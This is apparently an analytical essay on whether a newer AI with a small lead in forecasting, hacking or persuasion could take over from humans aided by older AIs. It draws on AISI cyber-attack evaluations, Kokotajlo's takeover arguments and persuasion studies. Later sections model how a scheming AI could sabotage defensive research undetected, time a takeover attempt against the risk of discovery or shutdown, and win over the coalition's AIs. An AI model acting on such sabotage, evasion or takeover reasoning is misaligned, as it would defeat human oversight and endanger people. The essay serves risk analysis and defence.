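Even the lowest anchor could explain Summer's result. At that rate, it would take about 275 bets, one after another, to turn $35 into $1.94 million, or about nine a week for seven months. But if each market accepts only $3,000, the trader can no longer bet the full Kelly stake once he has about $11,000. After that, he earns an average of $840 per bet however rich he is, so he would need about 2,300 bets, or 76 a week, to make $1.94 million. That is feasible for an AI that bets on hundreds of markets a week, but it doesn't prove that Summer's AI had such an edge.

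The Kelly rule also gives a rough sense of how much a newer generation of AI could win from an older one. A Kelly bettor who forecasts a probability of p when the market price is q multiplies their capital by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiple, times 100, is the score Metaculus uses to compare bots with professionals. On that scale, nine months of AI progress improved the bots' score by about 19 points, give or take 9. If the older bots' forecasts were the prices, a newer team betting against them could double its money in about four bets, or seven at the low end of that range, though people would soon stop offering such prices.

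These growth rates assume that the AI estimates its edge correctly. If it estimates a 64% chance but the true chance is 57%, staking 28% of its capital produces no long-run growth, even though the bet is still favourable. Traders therefore often stake a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, and the trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* stakes a quarter. Here that would be 7%, which doubles capital in about 40 bets if the true chance is 64% and still produces growth if it is 57%. Costs also slow growth. If the AI pays 52 cents for the contract instead of 50, it needs about 24 bets to double its capital at the full Kelly stake, instead of 17.

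### Many bets or one gamble

With a 64% forecast, the AI still loses 36% of its bets. After 17 independent bets with the Kelly stake, it has about a 24% chance of having less money than it started with. After 100 bets, that chance falls to about 9%, and its typical capital is 53 times the starting amount.

This works because a losing bettor keeps 72% of its capital and can bet again. If the AI staked everything each time, its average winnings would be higher, but it would have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of surviving 17 bets. The Kelly rule recommends staking everything only if the forecaster is certain to win. But some decisions don't allow a smaller stake. A government can't limit its risk by launching 28% of an invasion, and an AI that people would shut down after one failed takeover attempt would have the same problem. Better forecasting raises the chance that such a gamble succeeds,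 but the AI can't make up for a loss by trying again.

Even a repeatable edge takes time to pay off. If the AI could make only one bet at a time and each took four months to resolve, 17 bets would take almost six years. By then, its opponents would have far better AIs than the one it started with. A small edge is therefore worth most where results come quickly, as in trading, or where the AI can make many bets at once.

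Bets made at the same time may not be independent, though. Four of the 24 positions in FutureSearch's February portfolio depended on whether Jasmine Crockett or James Talarico would win the Democratic Senate primary in Texas. Those four made up about 31% of the money invested, and at least three of them would lose if Talarico won.

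## Network attack and defence across model generations

Network attackers can use a new AI model as soon as they get access to it, and many of the organisations they target have older AIs or none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures how well successive models attack simulated company networks.

### From half the steps to all of them

One of AISI's simulations, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

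In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, then two months old, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps on a simulated network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, which no earlier model had done, in 3 of 10 attempts.

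Ten attempts are too few to measure the gap between the two checkpoints. If they were equally good, the newer one would still come out this far ahead by chance a little under one time in five. The gap between Opus and Mythos Preview is clearer, because Mythos Preview got further on average and sometimes finished.

### How small gains compound

As with training on distant rewards, the chance of completing a series of independent steps shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The table shows how strongly that chance depends on the success rate per step.

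| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 52% | 13% |
| 99% | 72% | 37% |

If one failure ends the attempt, a small advantage on each step can become a large advantage over a long task. An AI that succeeds on 98% of steps would complete the 32-step task nearly three times as often as one that succeeds on 95%, and the 100-step task about 22 times as often. By the same calculation, the two Mythos checkpoints' results of 3 and 6 in 10 on the 32-step task correspond to success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step.

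Real steps vary in difficulty and are not independent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from such results whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or loses track of what it is doing in a long task. The difference matters to a coalition with plenty of computers. If its older AI fails by bad luck, the coalition can run more copies until one succeeds, but more copies won't help if the AI can't do step 12 at all.

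AISI also estimates how long a security task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with an 80% success rate. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model with a year's lead could handle tasks almost six times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the trend, though AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can no longer use them to find the model's limit.

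### A network with no planted way in

The Last Ones was an easy target. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, the models started with access to the network, and they weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

AISI later built harder simulations with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing secret commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing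 the simulation, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault didn't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In these runs, GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6 only in speed and cost. The median run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 to 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

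These results exaggerate the danger in some ways. A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who said the test was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. However, Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help.

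The security company Irregular compared the same two generations in tests it ran with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real, current software and devices, while Sol solved 34. It also covers some smaller sets of tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, predicted easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, predicted medium | 15% | 30% |
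| Real systems, predicted hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, predicted elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's predictions of difficulty were imprecise, since Sol did no worse on the challenges rated hard than on those rated easy. Even so, the new generation improved a lot almost everywhere except at the highest difficulty and in evading detection. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but "hardened" evidently covers a wide range, because AISI also uses the word for Zero Energy.

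### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use a new model before most attackers have it. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, some of them decades old. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the company instead set up Project Glasswing, which lets participating technology companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their products.

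AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about as good at attacking networks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI calls this lag preparation time, because defenders can use it to fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's security skills during 2027.

Fixing a flaw removes it for every attacker, however intelligent. AISI staff spent two weeks using several leading models to look for flaws in a copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

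Early access helps much less if the newer AI is the attacker. The coalition would then have to use its older AIs to search for flaws, or ask the newer AI to report flaws that it might conceal.

Defenders who search for flaws with an older AI also have to be extremely thorough, since the newer AI may need only one flaw that they missed. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws and the older AI finds each independently with probability 80%. On average it misses four, and it has only about a 1% chance of finding them all. To have an 82% chance of finding them all, it would need to find each with probability 99%.

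Defenders can reduce this problem by putting several barriers between the outside world and anything valuable. If the attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each of five independent barriers, it gets past all of them about 3% of the time. But if the same older AI checked every barrier, it may have missed the same kind of flaw in each.

### One alarm can be enough

The attacker has to complete every step, whereas the defenders may have to interrupt only one. Say the attacker succeeds at each of 32 steps with probability 98%, and each step also carries a 5% risk of an alarm that the defenders act on in time. The chance that the attack succeeds falls from 52% to

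(0.98 × 0.95)³² ≈ 10%

If the attacker reduces the risk of an alarm to 1% per step, its chance of success rises to 38%. So a newer AI's skill at avoiding detection could matter more than further improvement in its other skills. But Irregular found almost no difference between the two generations in this skill. That result comes from a small set of short challenges, and one pair of models can't establish a trend.

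In July 2026, an autonomous AI system driven by OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company was already using a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security records. A combination of related warnings revealed the intrusion.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July and dated its discovery to earlier that week. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the first recorded action on 9 July and the last on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. According to the timeline quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. The investigators recovered about 17,600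 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds over the whole period, with most of them on a single day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

Once Hugging Face's staff knew about the intrusion, they first tried to investigate it with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, and it helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, though the intruder had reached some internal data and passwords.

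This is one of the few real cases of defenders using an AI that was probably weaker than the attacker's. The older model was good enough to explain the attack, but it did so after the intruder had been inside for days. Hugging Face also has unusual expertise in running AI models, so most companies would probably have done worse.

### Proofs that don't depend on the attacker's intelligence

Testing can find flaws in a program but can't show that none remain. In formal verification, engineers write down exactly what a program must and must not do and prove mathematically that its code obeys this specification. If the proof is correct and the specification covers what matters, studying the code longer won't help even a more intelligent attacker, because the flaw it is looking for doesn't exist.

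The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of code matched their specification. The proof took some 20 person-years, which most companies could never afford for their own software. AI may make such proofs much cheaper, and a small, simple program can check a proof line by line, whoever wrote it. The coalition could therefore accept a proof even from an AI it didn't trust, provided that people who understood the specification had checked that it required the right behaviour.

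A proof covers only what its specification describes. It usually assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it can't stop an employee from giving away a password. Verified programs also have to run alongside a lot of unverified software.

### Old systems and slow repairs

Many organisations don't use the defences they already have. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. Energy companies, for example, still depend on old systems that weren't designed to connect to the internet, and older industrial equipment may be difficult to repair or unable to run modern protections. Four familiar causes accounted for 88% of the incidents at large organisations: flaws in public-facing programs, flaws in remote-access services, deceptive messages, and misuse of valid accounts.

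According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving them any ability that ordinary attackers lacked. A newer AI's extra intelligence would make little difference against targets like these, because an older AI would also get in.

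The NCSC wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days. To see why, suppose that 1,000 organisations run the same faulty program and that each day 10% of those still exposed install the patch. About 229 remain exposed after two weeks, and about 42 after a month. If 50% installed it each day, about one would remain after ten days. An attacker that wants money or computing power can attack any organisation that is still exposed. If it needs one particular bank or power company, the average speed of patching matters less than whether that organisation has installed the patch.

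The coalition could also close these gaps without better AI. Haigh's advice includes taking unprotected systems offline, using stronger logins, keeping tested backups and rehearsing for an attack. He acknowledged that none of it is new. The coalition is weak here because thousands of separate organisations have to act, and any that do nothing can endanger those that depend on them.

### Barak and Christiano on hardening

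Partly because he hoped AI would help people secure their computers, Barak preferred research on prevention to research on making AIs pursue the right goals. He thought hardening systems would also protect against people who used AI to cause massive harm, which he considered the more likely danger. Researchers could also work on prevention without speculating about AIs with long-term plans, which didn't yet exist.

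Christiano suggested that defenders might win in computer security despite a large gap in ability, but added that this wasn't yet true. The 2026 tests support both parts of his view. Astra broke into a network that was probably better protected than most, but neither model solved any of Irregular's elite challenges. AISI hasn't reported testing Astra against an active security team, so nobody knows how much difference one would make.

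They also disagreed about where more work was needed. Christiano estimated that the world was spending 100 to 1,000 times as much on computer security as on making AIs pursue the intended goals. He put the expected harm from poor security at perhaps a tenth of the harm from AIs with the wrong goals, though he thought other reasonable estimates of this ratio might differ from his by a factor of 10 or even 100. By his figures, security received 1,000 to 10,000 times as much money per unit of expected harm. He expected prevention to reduce the risk from future AIs only modestly, though it was clearly worthwhile for other reasons.

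Hardening computers also leaves other targets exposed, as Christiano warned. Engineers can fix a program and send the fix to every computer that runs it, but they can't do the same for a person who believes a false message. A newer AI that failed to break into a network might still persuade someone to let it in.

Christiano found Barak's plan frightening but thought it could at least delay trouble. A delay would help the coalition if its AIs improved faster than the attacker did. At the lag AISI measured, a model as good at security as today's best would be available for defenders to download in about half a year, but an attacker that kept improving would still be ahead.

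## Takeover by a side with a small lead

A newer AI with a lead in forecasting or hacking can take over only if it gains control of people, machines or weapons before its opponents can respond. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a fairly small lead could be enough. He later found a serious mistake in his argument, though he still defends parts of it.

### Thirty years' lead in a few months

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to people who expect AI to develop as industry did in the Industrial Revolution, gradually and in many places at once. They think the leading project will always have rivals just behind it who can join forces against it. Kokotajlo accepts, for the sake of argument, Paul Christiano's forecast of an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster. He still estimates at least a 30% chance that a single project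 or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

He borrowed the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about nine times in ten. He thinks that if countries had Elo ratings for war, the strongest country would have been more than 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier several times in the past 300 years. One of his examples is the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a 3-year lead would be enough in a world that changes 10 times faster, and a lead of about 4 months in one that changes 100 times faster. The newer AI's one-year lead falls within that range.

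A project could keep such a lead without producing more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use published discoveries, so the leader is whichever one has the most useful secrets. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but Kokotajlo expected a company to keep secrets better than a whole economy. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

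### Why faster progress doesn't help the leader

In Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks. The other is the time the rival would need to catch up. If the leader is L ideas ahead and the rival gains g ideas a year, the rival needs

L / g

years to reach the leader's present position. With a lead of 300 ideas over a rival that gains 100 a year, the leader is 3 years ahead. If progress everywhere becomes ten times faster and the leader's stock of secrets doesn't grow, it is less than four months ahead.

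Faster progress also shortens the lead needed for a takeover, but the leader still needs the same number of ideas. Thirty years at 100 ideas a year is 3,000 ideas, and so is 3 years at 1,000 ideas a year. A leader with 300 secret ideas has a tenth of what it needs at either speed. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

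The leader could still take over by producing a large share of all progress itself. Kokotajlo guessed that 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough if one company had that share when rapid progress began. He still believes that a lead of 4 months to 3 years would be enough in a fast-moving world, and that such leads are common. One reader suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and might not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough.

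A year's lead in AI would also take time to become a 30-year lead in weapons, because someone has to build what the AI designs, and factories and armies change much more slowly than software. Christiano agreed that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't expect a company to do so. Kokotajlo replied that a company could gain control of its government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, so it wouldn't have to fight.

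### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* sets out Kokotajlo's main evidence that a small group can take over a much larger one. His three cases, all from the early 1500s, are the Spaniards Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean.

| Conqueror | Own force | Target | What else helped |
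|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, 1,000 at the final assault | Aztec Empire, several million people | 80,000–200,000 local allies, smallpox |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 | Inca Empire, much bigger than the Aztec | Civil war, an epidemic, some Inca generals |
| Afonso, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies |

The invaders had better technology, but Kokotajlo doesn't think it was good enough to explain their success. Many Spaniards in Mexico exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders were better at strategy and diplomacy, mainly because they had more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples.

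If so, they won partly by out-predicting their opponents. Pizarro got close to the Inca emperor by promising peace, then killed his attendants and took him hostage. Cortés had already captured the Aztec emperor, so Pizarro had a good idea of how useful a hostage could be. The Incas knew the Spaniards were there but misjudged what they would dare to do.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a 2020 talk, Kokotajlo described takeover as a process of persuading people to obey. The conqueror doesn't have to beat all its rivals at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. A reader compared this to an epidemic, in which a small change can decide whether an infection spreads or dies out. Suppose a conqueror loses 10% of its force in each campaign. If it also recruits 15%, its force grows by 5% each time and is 2.7 times as large after 20 campaigns. If it recruits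 only 5%, about 36% of its force remains. A conqueror that was slightly better at predicting who would join it could therefore end up far stronger. This is probably the best argument that a small edge in prediction could lead to control.

### What historians add to the story

In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army. Another reader of Kokotajlo's talk cited the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and pointed out that Mexico contained many hostile peoples, who sought allies against one another and especially against the strongest local power. The people of Tlaxcala used Cortés against an old enemy as much as he used them. After the victory, the Spaniards left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through them, so direct control took much longer than the conquest.

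Many accounts of Spanish cleverness also come from the Spaniards. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that they presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native people as childlike to excuse their cruelty. Writers with these motives probably also exaggerated the Spaniards' skill. The evidence that the Spaniards were better diplomats is therefore weaker than the evidence that they had many allies.

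Disease also weakened both empires. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor Cuitláhuac a few months after he drove the Spaniards out of his capital. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac, and his sons then fought each other for the throne. After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He removed the limit after reading three history books. His best reason is that Afonso succeeded without a plague or a civil war. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

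Other expeditions with similar equipment failed. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, who defeated him and took over his soldiers. Narváez later led about 300 men into Florida, where he found no rich empire to capture and no powerful people who wanted help fighting one. Only four of them reached Mexico, eight years later. A small force could conquer an empire if the empire's subjects and neighbours were ready to join the attack, which is a reason to ask how united the coalition against a newer AI would be.

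### Is intelligence such a large advantage?

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that intelligence alone is less useful than people assume. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary person in the twenty-first century. Alice may work all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of people have learned and shared. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat cleverer than any one person might speed up such a project, but it couldn't replace all those people.

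Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Grace compares AIs with people who have the latest tools. An AI that made pictures by itself in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one who used the image generators of 2022. An AI that plans and acts by itself would still have some advantages, because it doesn't have to stop and consult a tool. Someone who multiplies quickly in her head will multiply more often than someone who has to find a calculator. When she is buying a house, though, the time it takes to fetch a calculator hardly matters. Grace therefore expects such AIs to have the greatest advantage in fast exchanges and the least in big, slow decisions.

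This argument is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2022. Grace meant tools that don't pursue goals of their own, and she warned that it might be impossible to make them as capable as systems that do. Leading AI systems now work by themselves for hours, so the coalition's tools may be much the same kind of system as its opponent.

She adds that money, allies and a trustworthy reputation also help people gain power. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. So clever individuals don't automatically take control. But most clever people live under laws that stop them from trying, so these examples are weaker evidence about a contest in which one side is willing to steal and kill.

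Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs could be dangerous because of their numbers, even if they were no smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he estimates that whoever trained the first AI with human-level abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei more recently estimated that the computers used for training could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei has a commercial interest as the head of Anthropic, but the two estimates imply roughly similar amounts of work.

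A hundred thousand copies of the newer AI could divide up work as the people on the Manhattan Project did, which answers Grace's point about that project. Copying helps much less with forecasting, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The coalition can also copy its AIs, so the newer AI outnumbers its opponents only if it controls more computers or if the coalition's AIs join it.

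### Defences from the second-best AI

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI in this story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that if the best AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best could install air filters and sensors in buildings.

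He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, immediate warnings to infected people could cut it to a third of that, and stronger immune defences could divide it by another 1.5. Together these measures would reduce it by a factor of

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles typically spreads from one patient to about 15 people if none of them is immune. With all three defences, each patient would infect fewer than one person on average, and an outbreak would die out. The calculation assumes that the measures don't overlap, and people would have to install most of them in advance. But Buterin thinks even imperfect defences could deter an attack, because an already powerful AI would risk losing its position if the attack partly failed.

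These defences don't require better forecasts, since an air filter works whether or not anyone predicted the disease. But Buterin says they depend on three conditions. Local authorities that the AI doesn't control must run physical security, the AI mustn't be able to hack and disable all the defences, and it mustn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He calls his arguments speculative, and he expects defence to fail if one side gets very far ahead.

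Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a friendly AI could block any particular method of attack. But he thought that defenders six months behind would probably lose if AI progressed as rapidly as *AI 2027* describes, because the stronger AI could find a method they had missed or sabotage their defences. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, leaving the trustworthy AIs further behind.

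Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought a six-month delay might not matter much, because building things takes years for an attacker too. That would be true if the attacker needed new factories. An attack that used existing laboratories and computers might take weeks, leaving the coalition with only the defences it had already built. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, doubted that people would build defences in time. He asked why nobody had made an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before such cases appeared.

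### Would people know they were in a contest?

The coalition can't use its larger resources until it realises it has an opponent. Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but he compares it to a revolution, in which people often avoid hopeless attacks and then rise up suddenly when they see a chance of winning. An AI could likewise behave well for years while companies installed more copies of it.

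In 2025, Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed how a company might catch an AI that was secretly holding back research on defences. Davidson suggested asking the AI for the 50 most promising projects and having human experts make their own list. If the AI kept missing the experts' best ideas, the company would have reason to suspect it. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could work hard on projects that didn't threaten its plans and do the important ones badly. Employees would disagree about whether this was sabotage or a difference of opinion, so the company might do nothing.

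Suppose the employees start with a 10% suspicion of sabotage. An honest AI misses an important idea in 30% of reviews, and a saboteur does so in 60%. If the AI misses an important idea in five independent reviews in a row, the employees should raise their suspicion to 78%. But if a more careful saboteur would miss an important idea in only 36% of reviews, the same five failures raise their suspicion to 22%. The more careful saboteur is harder to catch, but it also blocks far fewer useful projects.

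Better forecasting would help here only if it included better predictions of this one opponent's intentions and abilities. Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress, which isn't encouraging.

### Persuading members to leave

Once the coalition noticed the threat, its members would have to act together, and a persuasive AI might try to prevent that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AIs persuade people in written conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much more agreement rose after these conversations than after a chat about something unrelated.

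| Persuader | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 10 |
| AI without those limits | About 13–14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI and examples of what it would have said in their place. Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, AIs were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations to Save the Children.

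Much of the AI's advantage came from how quickly it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters. So the experiment doesn't show that the AI was much better at predicting what would persuade each person. Last year's AIs can also write long, fast replies, and the coalition could use them to answer a newer AI's arguments.

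The experiment also left each person alone with one persuader. Buterin wants everyone to have a personal AI that checks messages for manipulation, even if it is slightly less intelligent than the AI that sends them. He thinks it might be enough if only politicians, officials and a few other main decision-makers had one. Nobody in these experiments had such an assistant, so we can't learn from them how well it would work.

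The harm that persuasion could do depends on how the coalition makes decisions. Suppose 20 governments agree to restrict the newer AI, and it has an independent 5% chance of persuading each one to leave. All 20 would stay only 36% of the time. If the agreement could work with any 15 of them, it would survive more than 99.9% of the time. If the AI's chance of persuading each government doubled to 10%, that figure would fall only to about 99%. In this example, being able to lose five members matters more than the doubling. In practice, one government's departure might encourage others to leave, as happens when countries fear being the last to keep a burdensome promise.

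Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that countries would find it harder to share AI research than to join a trade embargo, because research depends on a small number of talented people who talk face to face. He has since co-written *AI 2040*, a set of policy proposals that he discussed in a Lawfare podcast. It describes a future in which the United States and China are so open about their AI research that neither feels it has to race. Such openness would also make it harder for one project to build up the secret stock of ideas in his original argument.

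### If the coalition's AIs change sides

Karnofsky shares Christiano's worry that the coalition's AIs might join the attack. If they did, he thinks a balance of power among companies and governments would help little. Abram Demski, replying to Buterin, added that AIs would also produce the defensive technology and could deliver poor versions of anything that might stop them. He argued that even a thousand AI companies might not provide independent protection, because they would train their models with similar methods and data.

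A simple calculation shows how much loyalty matters. Suppose the newer AI runs on 10% of the world's AI computing power, the coalition's AIs run on the other 90%, and the newer AI does twice as much work per computer. It then does 0.2 units of work to the coalition's 0.9, which gives the coalition an advantage of 4.5 to 1. If the newer AI were three times as productive, the coalition would still have an advantage of 3 to 1. But if it is only twice as productive and 39% of the coalition's AIs change sides, each side does 0.55 units. If the disloyal AIs stopped working instead of changing sides, 78% of the coalition's AIs would have to stop for the two sides to be equal.

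In a contest between a newer AI and humans assisted by earlier AI systems, the loyalty of the earlier systems seems to matter more than anything else. A modest gain in forecasting accuracy could hardly have as large an effect, unless it helped the newer AI win those systems over. Disloyal systems would also be useless as guards.

Even if the coalition's AIs weren't loyal to people, they wouldn't necessarily join the newer one. Another participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay suggested that an AI might prefer to help humans against its rivals if humans let it have most of the future's resources in return. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce such a deal, so the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Lukas Finnveden thought humanity was unlikely to make a believable offer of that size, and he expected several AIs with harmful goals to cooperate and divide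 the gains.

Grace points out that distrust can also protect people. If an AI is only slightly better than a combination of people and simpler tools, an employer who can't check its goals has a good reason not to use it. Companies might therefore keep it away from the most sensitive work. But the same employer may not be able to check the older AIs' goals either. Kokotajlo replied to Buterin that in the story's worst ending, nobody learns how to make AIs loyal to anyone. His colleague Eli Lifland thought the more important question was whether people could learn to test an AI's goals, which would let them choose the trustworthy systems.

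### How long can the newer AI wait?

If the newer AI is too weak to win now, it might wait until it has more copies, money and allies. Karnofsky writes that people would provide most of these, because using AI is profitable, and that they might eventually give AIs control of robots, vehicles and military equipment. Grace expects such an AI to gain resources more slowly, since its owners would receive the money it earned and people could refuse it property and legal rights.

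Waiting would also give the coalition time to improve its defences and its own AIs. By Kokotajlo's corrected argument, the newer AI's lead would eventually shrink unless it made a large share of all discoveries itself and kept them secret. The AI's developer might also replace it with a better model within months. Its plans might survive if it helped to train its successor and passed on its goals, but researchers might notice the attempt.

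Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that people discover the AI's plans or replace it. It then has a 54% chance of lasting a year. If an immediate attempt would succeed with probability 20%, waiting makes sense only if the chance of success in a year would be above

0.20 / 0.54 ≈ 37%

If the monthly risk were 15%, the AI would have only a 14% chance of lasting the year, and no improvement could make waiting worthwhile. Frequent checks and replacements could therefore push the AI to act early, while it was weaker, or not to act at all.

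Good forecasting would be especially useful to an AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover, because a failed attempt might be its only one. But the people who run the AI could change the odds of success by inspecting it more often, without having to forecast better than it does.
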